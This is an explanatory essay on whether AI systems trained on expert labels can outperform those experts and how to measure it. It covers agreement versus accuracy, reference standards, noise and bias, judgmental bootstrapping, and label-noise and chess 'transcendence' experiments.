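# Can AI systems trained on human judgement exceed it, and how can real improvement be told from different errors?

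## What does it mean for a model to match or exceed expert judgement?

Many AI systems learn from expert labels, which are answers given by human experts. For example, radiologists mark which scans show a tumour, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its answers on those scans come close to theirs. Developers often test the finished model on new cases that experts have also labelled, and report how often it gives the expert's answer.

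If the expert's label counts as the correct answer, the expert is right by definition and a model can at best tie. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, point out that this practice assumes humans are superior to any model trained on their labels. Yet researchers report models that outperform the people they learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to predict the next move in records of online chess games. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 and another only on games by players rated up to 1,300. At suitable settings, both played at a rating of around 1,500. A third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not exceed that rating.

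The puzzle combines a doubt about learning with a problem of measurement. The doubt is whether a system built to imitate can become better than its source. The chess result suggests that it can, apparently because the networks average away the players' different mistakes. Chess avoids the measurement problem because the winner of a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. Scan reading has no such independent result, so a model could surpass its teachers without the usual score showing it.

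### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose a model and a radiologist read the same 1,000 scans and answer yes or no to the question whether a tumour is present. Suppose also that biopsies and later follow-up establish the correct answer for every scan. The results come out like this:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 850 | 70 | 920 |
| **Model wrong** | 50 | 30 | 80 |
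| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is how often a judge gives the correct answer, which is 90% of the time for the expert and 92% for the model. Agreement is how often the two give the same answer, correct or not. They agree on the 850 scans that both get right and on the 30 that both get wrong, because each scan has only one possible wrong answer. They therefore agree on 880 scans, or 88%.

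If the model is scored against the expert's labels instead of the biopsies, the expert gets 100% and the model 88%. This counts 120 of the model's answers as errors, although the expert was wrong on 70 of those scans, and it counts as correct 30 scans that both misread. A perfect copy of the expert would score 100% while being right on 900 scans, 20 fewer than the model, and a flawless model would score 90%.

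If a model agrees with an expert on 88% of 1,000 scans, and the expert is right on 90% of them, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 78% to 98%. If the expert was right in all 120 disagreements, the model was right on only 780 scans. If instead the model was right on all 100 scans the expert got wrong, and wrong on just 20 others, it was right on 980.

People who evaluate medical tests have long known about this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which diagnostic devices may be sold, and its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. It adds that a new test will agree poorly with its comparator if it is better, and may also do so if it is worse, and that no statistical method can tell which is the case from agreement alone. "Poorly" is a little strong for the scans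 above, where even a flawless model would disagree with the expert only when the expert errs. But the warning still applies, and it is easier to overlook when the disagreement is small.

The phrase "human-level performance" can hide the same confusion. In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng gives an example in which one person labels photographs of phones as scratched or not scratched, and those labels are treated as the truth. A second person disagrees on one photograph in ten, so human-level performance is measured as 90%. A model that reaches 91% exceeds that figure, but it may only have learned the first labeller's habits. In Ng's example, everybody agrees about scratches under 1 mm and over 3 mm, and the labellers are inconsistent only in between. A model that has learned where the first labeller draws the line will outscore the second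 labeller without detecting scratches any better. Ng advises agreeing on a cut-off before trying to beat the 90%.

### Where the correct answer comes from

Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer that comes from somewhere other than the judges being compared. In medicine, the source of that answer is called the reference standard. It is the best available way of establishing whether the condition is present, and it does not use the output of the test being evaluated. It may be a single laboratory test, a combination of tests with clinical follow-up, or a set of criteria that a panel of experts draws up in advance. A reference standard can still be wrong, and deciding whose answer should serve as the standard is often the hardest part of a study. Adjudication is a further review, by a person, a panel or a test, that decides which answer to a case is correct. Investigators often adjudicate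 only the cases on which model and expert differ. In the example, that would settle 120 scans but leave the 30 shared mistakes uncorrected.

A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of mistake, missed tumours and false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. In an FDA example, 51 of 220 people have the condition. The test flags 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and clears 168 of the other 169, a specificity of 99.4%. Overall it is right on 212 people, about 96%, but answering "no" to all 220 would be right 77% of the time and would find nobody who is ill. For a disease that affects one person in a hundred, answering "no" to everyone is 99% accurate.

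Agreement figures have this weakness too. Overall agreement can be high even when the two judges hardly ever agree on a positive case, so the FDA discourages reporting it alone. When the comparator is not a reference standard, the FDA asks investigators to calculate the figures in the same way as sensitivity and specificity but to call them positive and negative percent agreement, so that nobody mistakes them for accuracy. For the 1,000 scans, the model's 92% against the expert's 90% does not yet establish that the model is the safer reader. The 70 scans that only the model got right could be healthy ones on which the expert raised a false alarm, and the 50 that only the expert got right could be tumours the model missed.

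### Noise and bias

How far a model can improve on experts depends heavily on the kind of errors the experts make. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate two kinds with teams of friends at a shooting range. A team is biased if its shots cluster well to one side of the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter with no common direction. For experts, noise means unwanted variation in their judgements of the same case.

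When the judgement is a number, the two add up exactly. Take a lesion that is really 20 mm across, and five radiologists who measure it at 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25 mm. Their average is 23 mm, so the bias is 3. Their readings lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 mm away from that average, and the mean of the squares of those distances, the variance, is 2. Against the true size their errors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mm, and the squares of those average 11, which is 3² + 2. In general:

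mean squared error = bias² + variance

This is because each reader's error is *b* + *d*, where *b* is the group's average error and *d* is how far that reader's error is from the average. The square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The middle term averages to zero over the readers, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Evan Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the equation is trivial but extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. He suspected that noise is often the larger of the two.

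A second group of radiologists measures the same lesion at 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 mm. Their average is exactly right, so their mean squared error equals their variance, which is 8. Their readings are spread twice as widely as the first group's but are more accurate. Someone who didn't know the true size would see only the spread and trust the less accurate group. Averaging the readings also helps the second group more. It reduces their squared error from 8 to zero, but the first group's only from 11 to 9, because the first group's readings all err in the same direction.

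Investigators can measure noise without knowing any correct answers, by giving the same cases to interchangeable professionals and comparing their judgements. When Kahneman and his co-authors did this with an insurer's underwriters, the executives expected differences of about 10%, but the figure was closer to 55%, as Nesterak recounts from their book *Noise*. Investigators cannot tell from such an exercise whether the premiums were too high or too low overall, because that requires knowing the right premium.

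The same distinction applies to yes-or-no answers, which can be combined by majority vote instead of averaged. If three radiologists in ten miss a tumour, the vote still finds it, but if nine in ten miss it, the vote misses it too. The second case is a shared error, and a model trained on the radiologists' labels cannot detect it from those labels.

### Which humans?

A claim that a model "exceeds human experts" also needs to specify which human it is compared with. Xu and colleagues compare models with the average annotator, which they define as one annotator drawn at random from the group. Zhang and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring their model to do better than the best expert who contributed to the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) refers to language models with capabilities beyond the scope of any one person. A system could meet that description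 through breadth, by knowing medicine about as well as a doctor and law about as well as a lawyer, without outperforming either in their own field.

A panel of experts is usually harder to beat than any of its members. A DeepLearning.AI course lecture, *Understanding human level performance*, supposes a medical task on which a typical doctor errs 1% of the time, an experienced doctor 0.7% and a team of doctors 0.5%. A model with an error rate of 0.8% would then be better than the typical doctor but worse than the experienced one. According to the lecture, the right comparison depends on the purpose. Surpassing a single doctor may be enough to justify putting a system into use, but the team's error rate is a better guide to the lowest error anyone could reach from the same images.

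The same thing happens with the 1,000 scans. The model is right on 92% of them, so it beats a radiologist who is right on 90%. A majority vote of three such radiologists would be right about 97% of the time if they err independently. If they always err on the same scans, their vote stays at 90% and the model does better. So whether the model beats a panel depends on how much of the experts' error is noise.

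A comparison between a model and experts also depends on how much time the experts have. *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) reports a contest to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The test set held 129 slides, 49 of them with cancer, and the organisers checked every difficult or apparently clean slide with a chemical stain that shows up tumour cells. They scored the algorithms and pathologists by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer receives a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen slide without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best algorithm reached 0.994. Eleven pathologists, with a limit of about two hours for the whole set, averaged 0.810, and the best of them reached 0.884. Another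 pathologist, who had no time limit, took about 30 hours and reached 0.966.

The algorithm's lead is large over the eleven hurried pathologists but slight over the twelfth, and its confidence interval overlaps with hers (0.983 to 0.999 for the algorithm, 0.927 to 0.998 for her). The eleven seldom raised false alarms, with a mean specificity of 98.5%, but their sensitivity was 62.8%, compared with 93.8% for her. They mostly missed small metastases, catching 92.9% of the slides with large metastases and 38.3% of those with only small ones. Lack of time to search probably explains much of that, although she is one person and she read on a screen while they used microscopes. The algorithm was also the best of 32 entries on those same slides, so its score somewhat overstates its accuracy. The eleven are the right comparison for a hospital whose pathologists have a minute per slide, but not for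 a claim that the algorithm detects what pathologists cannot.

Recent AI evaluations use human baselines that differ at least as widely. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline. Because a different person may supply the best attempt each time, this baseline can be higher than any single expert would reach across several tasks, but as few as two experts may have tried a given task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A model could comfortably exceed that baseline and still be far behind any specialist. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose placing each system on the whole distribution of human performance instead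 of comparing it with a single point such as "average person" or "expert". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, more modestly recommends reporting how many people took part, their qualifications and, for experts, their field.

This is easy to sort out for the 1,000 scans because the correct answers are given and the expert is one known radiologist. Real studies seldom start with either. Can a model trained on experts' answers be right more often than the experts, and how would anyone know?

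## Why can a formula copied from an expert outpredict the expert?

By 1970, psychologists had shown that a very simple model trained on an expert's answers can be right more often than the expert. They asked an expert to judge a few hundred cases, each described by the same few numerical measures, and used linear regression to find the weighted sum of those measures that came closest to the expert's judgements. This formula could then judge new cases in the expert's place. Researchers call the method judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in statistical resampling. The formula's weights come entirely from the expert's judgements, because researchers fit it without using the correct answers, yet it often predicts those answers better than the expert does.

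### From Meehl to Goldberg

The idea grew out of a dispute in clinical psychology. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and found that the formulas did at least as well. Researchers had built those formulas from the recorded outcomes of earlier patients or students. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* gives an example from the University of Oregon's psychology department. A formula based on applicants' test scores, college grades and the selectivity of their college correlated at 0.38 with the ratings that professors later gave them as graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19, although Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

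Studies in this field nearly always measure accuracy by correlation. A correlation of 1 means that predictions and correct answers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Constant errors don't affect it. A clinician who rates every patient two points too high gets the same correlation as one who rates them correctly, so these studies can detect noise but not a bias that is the same for every case.

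Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked how judgements can be improved when there are no outcome records to learn from. He imagined a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from telephone calls how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, and who only occasionally hears what happened afterwards. If those estimates correlate at 0.40 with the truth, Goldberg thought it might be possible to improve them without collecting outcomes, because a clinician "has his days". When he is bored, ill or distracted, he may judge the same case differently than he would on another day, and this random variation can only make him less accurate. A formula fitted to his judgements gives the same answer to the same case every time, so if it captures how he usually weighs the information, it keeps his knowledge without the random variation.

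To test this, Goldberg reanalysed judgements that Meehl had collected on a task with known answers. The cases were 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic, in roughly equal numbers. Each patient had completed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated each patient from these scores alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores, so a formula that merely added them up should do badly. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, with one weight per score, and compared both the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

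| | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Most accurate formula copied from a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Formula copied from that average | 0.33 |
| Typical formula copied from a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it came from in 25 of the 29 comparisons. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, whom they had not been fitted to, they were still more accurate than the psychologists 72% of the time.

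The typical gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31, and both figures are low. The diagnoses were themselves clinical judgements, although they drew on more information than the questionnaire. So the formulas came closer than the psychologists did to a better-informed expert opinion. Those diagnoses are a weaker standard than a biopsy, but they are still separate from the labels the formulas learned from.

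### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with an equation from a framework called the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced. It treats the expert's judgement and the correct answer as two things that can each be predicted from the same pieces of information, called cues. One regression predicts the correct answers from the cues, and another predicts the expert's judgements from them. The expert's accuracy is then:

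r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the correct answers.
- R_e is the correlation between the correct answers and the best linear formula for predicting them. It measures how predictable the task is from the cues.
- R_s is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the formula fitted to them. It measures how closely the expert follows a fixed weighting of the cues.
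- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is close to 1 if the expert weighs the cues much as the best formula does.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert knows something useful that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

The equation follows from splitting both the correct answers and the expert's judgements into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. When both variables are scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the predicted part of the correct answers has a standard deviation of R_e and the remainder has one of √(1 − R_e²). For the judgements, the standard deviations are R_s and √(1 − R_s²). Regression leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with every cue, so neither remainder correlates with either predicted part. The correlation between the judgements and the correct answers is therefore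 the sum of G·R_e·R_s, which comes from the two predicted parts, and the term with C, which comes from the two remainders.

A formula copied from the expert reproduces only the predicted part of the expert's judgements, with no remainder, so the term with C disappears. It also applies its weights with perfect consistency, so R_s becomes 1 and the formula's accuracy is G·R_e.

Suppose a doctor predicts how long patients will survive from their age, the size of their tumour and a blood test. Let R_e and R_s both be 0.8 and G be 0.95. The formula's accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, whatever the value of C. For the doctor, the first term of the equation is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.608. Both square roots are 0.6, so the second term is 0.36 × C. If C is 0.1, the doctor's accuracy is 0.608 + 0.036 = 0.644, which is below the formula's. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.42. If C is 0.5,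 the doctor reaches 0.608 + 0.18 = 0.788 and beats the formula. In that case the doctor may have noticed how frail some patients looked, or may know that a high blood result matters only in older patients, and the formula cannot represent that knowledge.

Copying an expert into a formula removes noise, but it also removes any knowledge the formula cannot express. Accuracy rises only if removing the noise helps more than losing the knowledge hurts. Both outcomes occur in Goldberg's data. Among 200 patients from one setting, all 29 formulas beat their psychologists. Among 181 patients from another, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the typical formula 0.13. In that second group, G was 0.24, so the psychologists weighted the scores poorly, but C was 0.19, the highest of the seven groups. About half of their accuracy came from the part of their judgement that the formula left out.

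The equation also shows that a copied formula cannot correct the expert's errors in weighting cues. If the expert gives too much weight to a misleading cue, the formula does too, so G is low for both, and greater consistency will not raise it.

### How inconsistent are experts?

The insurer's underwriters differed widely from one another, but Goldberg's argument also depends on each expert judging the same case differently at different times. He names boredom, fatigue and illness as causes without measuring them. The most direct evidence in his paper comes from J. K. Cooke, who had six experts judge college students' adjustment from the same personality questionnaire. On a retest, the average of the six experts' judgements was more repeatable than any one expert's, so no expert's judgements were fully repeatable.

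An expert who always applies the same complicated rule will have an R_s below 1 if the rule isn't a weighted sum, so a low R_s doesn't prove that the expert is inconsistent. Only repeated judgements of the same case can show whether the expert is inconsistent or is following a complicated rule. Many researchers still use R_s as a measure of inconsistency. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe it as how reliably a judge reaches the same decision from the same information. Goldberg defends this use on the grounds that earlier research had found linear formulas to predict experts about as well as the experts' repeatability allows, which would leave little room for complicated rules.

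His own results offer a more convincing check. If the formulas are more accurate because they remove noise, they should lose their advantage once the noise has been removed from the judgements. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removes much of it, and R_s rises from 0.77 for the typical psychologist to 0.89 for the averaged ratings. A formula copied from the averaged ratings was slightly less accurate than the ratings themselves, at 0.33 against 0.35. This fits the noise explanation well, but it doesn't show how much of the noise came from individual psychologists being inconsistent, because averaging also cancels lasting differences between them.

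The average of the 29 experts' ratings also predicted better than the typical formula copied from one expert (0.35 against 0.31). Goldberg concluded that pooling several experts may generally improve accuracy more than modelling one. Pooling requires every expert to judge every case. With a formula copied from the pooled ratings, the experts only have to give their ratings once, and most of the benefit remains. Copying pooled ratings is also closer to how modern systems learn from many people's answers.

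### Does the formula capture expertise?

Goldberg's explanation is that experts have a sound way of weighing the evidence but apply it inconsistently. Dawes pointed out that, if so, a formula with the expert's weights should beat one with arbitrary weights, since both formulas are perfectly consistent.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this on five datasets. For each one they generated 10,000 formulas with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The first row below uses Goldberg's data, and the next three concern graduate students. In the last row, people estimated values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses according to their size, shape and greyness. The figures are average correlations with the correct answers.

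| Task | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

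The copied formulas predicted better than the judges in all five cases. But formulas with random weights did about as well overall as the copied ones, and formulas with equal weights did better than the copied ones in all five cases. The copied formula clearly beat the random ones only in the ellipse task, where people had received feedback after every estimate.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar rankings. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have the same variance, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at 0.80, even though the weights are swapped. If the cues are positively correlated, the correlation between the sums is even higher. This also helps explain why a linear formula could do well on the ellipses, whose true values came from multiplying the three features in pairs.

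Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and poor at combining it. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recording a set of features and then rating each case's overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression trained on the survival times could predict survival from the recorded features. A formula copied from the overall ratings didn't have this benefit, because it was fitted to judgements that were themselves almost unrelated to survival. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) puts that formula's advantage over the pathologists at −0.01.

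Goldberg and Dawes largely agree about noise, since even a random formula wins partly by being consistent. They disagree about what remains once the noise is removed, and on these five tasks Dawes has the better case. A copied formula may beat its expert because of the cues people chose before it was fitted, rather than because it captured any subtle skill in the expert's judgements. A fair test of what a model has learned from an expert therefore needs to compare it with a crude formula as well as with the expert.

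Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and the formulas copied from them about 72%, and most officers beat their own formula. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values. He rescaled them and refitted the formulas, and 72% of the formulas now beat their officers. This weakens the exception, but Goldberg chose the rescaling after seeing the formulas lose. The reversal also shows that the result can depend on how researchers prepare the cues. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or their formulas.

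### How large is the gain?

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the formulas copied from them averaged 0.64, a gain of 0.09. But most of those people were novices. The gain was 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training, and 0.01 for experts.

The lens model equation helps explain why the gain almost vanishes for experts. They were about as consistent as novices, with an average R_s of 0.83 against 0.79, so they had nearly as much noise to remove. But C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Putting the experts' averages into the equation suggests that inconsistency lowered their accuracy by about 0.09, while knowledge outside the formula raised it by about 0.06. These figures are rough, because multiplying averages generally doesn't give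 the average of the products, but they suggest that the experts knew things the formulas could not capture.

Karelaia and Hogarth also found larger gains where researchers gave people the cues as numbers than where people had to work out the cues themselves. Someone who looks at a scan or talks to a patient can pick up information that nobody wrote down, and a formula that uses only the recorded numbers misses it.

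Two features of their data probably make the formulas look more accurate than they are. They calculated each formula's accuracy as G·R_e instead of testing it on new cases. And when a paper did not report C, they assumed it was zero, meaning that people knew nothing beyond the formula. They thought this was reasonable for laboratory tasks, where the experimenter controls all the information, but suspected that it contributes to the larger gains in laboratory studies.

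Kaufmann and Wittmann excluded studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, reasoning that professionals rarely get such feedback. That left 35 studies with 52 tasks. The formulas beat people on 42 of the tasks, with an average gain of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts (−0.07 to 0.10) includes zero.

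The average gain in psychology was 0.14, but that depends heavily on eight students who tried to predict other people's scores on an attitude scale, for whom the formulas gained about 0.7. For experts in psychology, the gain was 0.03. In medicine, the average gain was zero, but the tasks were quite different. The formula gained 0.08 in judging the severity of heart failure, while some formulas lost by more than 0.1 in estimating IQ from inkblot tests. In weather forecasting, the gain was zero or very slightly negative on all five tasks. Under the equation, this could be because forecasters are so consistent that a formula has little noise to remove, or because they know enough beyond the formula to make up for their noise.

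Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a much larger gain of 0.23, from a subset of 31 studies, after correcting the correlations for flaws such as unreliable measurement of the outcomes. Kaufmann and colleagues had argued that such flaws distort the uncorrected figures. The corrected figures estimate what the studies would have found with perfect measurement. For medicine, the correction raises the gain from 0.01 to 0.35, but nobody has observed a gain that large in medicine. The gain of 0.07 is the better guide to what happens when a formula replaces a person.

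Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, measured the effect in a preregistered experiment, without relying on correlations. They asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities: one in the US, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. Half the participants could first look at the yearly temperature curve of a large US city of their choice. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each participant's 12 estimates for a city and used the curve in place of the estimates.

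Smoothing reduced the average error by about 5% in both groups, which was 0.75°F of the 16.1°F error among participants without a US curve to look at and 0.63°F of the 12.7°F error among those who had seen one. With so many people the effect is statistically very clear, but it is small, and seeing the US curve reduced error far more. A cruder method that averaged the estimates for the months before and after worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit came from removing random variation and not from the particular curve. These participants were not experts, and the curves covered the same months that they had estimated, so the experiment is weak evidence about new cases.

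Smoothing had no clear effect for US cities and helped most in the southern hemisphere, where people made their largest errors. Even there, it could remove only random errors. If a participant didn't know that Sydney's seasons are reversed and put its hottest month in July, the smoothed curve would still peak in midwinter.

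## How can a learning system outperform the people it imitates?

Smoothing cancels some of the random error in one person's estimates, and voting can cancel random error across several people. Suppose three experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and err independently, meaning that one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such experts, the majority is right on 94.2%.

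Voting helps here only because each expert is right more often than not. If each were right in 40% of cases, a majority of three would be right in only 35.2%. But when a question has many possible answers, the correct one needs only more votes than any other, not a majority. If 20% of people read a blurred digit correctly and the rest spread their answers evenly over the nine wrong digits, each wrong digit gets about 9% of the votes. A large enough group will then almost certainly pick the right digit.

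### Training as a kind of vote

A vote needs several answers to the same case, but most training data has only one or a few labels per case. A model can get a similar effect from cases that resemble each other. Suppose 100 scans show nearly the same shadow, every shadow is a tumour, and each scan has one radiologist's label, with 80 of the labels correct. A model that cannot tell these scans apart fits the labels best by giving each scan an 80% probability of a tumour. If it has to answer yes or no, it answers yes every time, and is right even on the 20 scans with wrong labels. A model that memorised each label would repeat those 20 errors.

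In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues tested how far this effect can go by replacing some of the training labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with randomly chosen wrong digits. They did this once, before training, so the network could not average the noise away by seeing the same image with different labels. The network misread 1.01% of new images when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. In the last case, it was right almost 92% of the time despite learning from labels that were right only 20% of the time.

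Training on labels with random errors takes more data. Guan and colleagues estimated how much more from the mutual information between a label and the true digit, which measures how much seeing the label reduces uncertainty about the digit. A correct label gives 2.3 units of information, and a label that is wrong 80% of the time gives 0.044. So 60,000 of these noisy labels should be equivalent to 60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3, or about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

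The errors in this experiment didn't depend on what the images looked like, but experts' errors usually do. A radiologist who overlooks faint tumours will mislabel many similar scans in the same way, so the labels on those scans repeat the mistake instead of correcting it.

### Why the most probable answer can beat the best source

The digit network chose one answer for each image. Systems that generate text or chess moves often draw their answers at random instead, according to the probabilities they have learned. Zhang and colleagues proved that this difference can determine whether a model achieves "transcendence", their term for outperforming its best source.

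Their proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that the model has unlimited data. Training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the data. The model therefore ends up with the average of the experts' probabilities. If it draws its answers from that average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores:

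R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

Here R₁ to R_k are the scores of the *k* experts. An average cannot be higher than the highest score in it, so under these assumptions a perfect imitator cannot outperform the best expert, and matches that expert only if all the experts are equally good.

A system trained to imitate people can outperform them by choosing the most probable answer. Suppose two chess players face the same position equally often. Each finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite wrong move, which is different for each player. Across both players, the right move is played 40% of the time and each wrong move 30%, so a system that learns these frequencies and always chooses the most common move will be right every time in that position.

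| | Wrong move A | Right move | Wrong move B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Model trained on both | 30% | 40% | 30% |

A model that samples moves from its probabilities finds the right move 40% of the time, as often as the players do. A model that always plays its most probable move finds the right one every time, even though it is neither player's most frequent choice.

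Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model draws from the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the more probable answers, usually by raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example, the right move's probability rises to 47% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 90% at 0.1. It approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, where the model always picks the answer most common among its sources.

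Zhang and colleagues show that a model sampled at a sufficiently low temperature outperforms the best expert if, and only if, always choosing its most probable answer would. If both players had favoured the same wrong move, lowering the temperature would have made the model play it every time. Lowering the temperature also works when the model imitates a single expert who knows the best answer but sometimes answers at random. This is similar to Goldberg's argument for the formula copied from one psychologist.

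### What the chess networks gained

The chess networks were a test of this theory. Each had 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Zhang and colleagues drew on a collection of about a billion games from Lichess, an online chess server. They gave the networks the moves and results as text, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the networks, the researchers had each one play 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three strength levels. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

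The networks trained on the two weaker groups of players, rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300, outplayed those groups only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. They reached ratings of about 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays its most probable move.

To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took positions from 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players, and used Stockfish to estimate its chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average chance of winning from 37.80% to 39.95%. The gain was small in most positions and above 5 percentage points in some. This fits the voting explanation, because weak players often play reasonably until they make one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move avoids most of the blunders.

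The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 showed no such gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data was not diverse enough. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a player rated 2,000 who does the same. To check this, they measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found the least variation in the data that went up to 1,500.

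That measurement supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. It mostly covers openings and endgames, because positions in the middle of a game seldom recur. Both successful networks also stopped near 1,500, which would happen if that was roughly the limit for a network of this size playing without a board. A network of the same size that reached well above 1,500 after training on stronger players would rule out such a limit.

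A simulation by Zhang and colleagues isolates the effect of diversity better. Five artificial experts labelled data with different random distortions of one correct rule, and a simple model learned from their labels. The model beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. In both experiments, the model improved by removing errors. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that it found solutions a human expert could not.

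### Combining what different people know

Voting treats every source alike, but people know different things. Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to outperform its sources: denoising, selection and generalisation. They tested each with invented facts about fictional people, places and other entities, so that a language model could not already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about these entities. They trained language models on the paragraphs and then asked the models to complete individual facts.

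**Denoising** is the voting effect. It requires experts who write about the same subjects and make uncorrelated errors. When each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most probable answer got over 80% of the questions right. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. The most probable answer was usually correct because the experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, as with the digits. The number of experts mattered because each one held the same false beliefs throughout, so extra paragraphs from one expert would only repeat the same mistakes.

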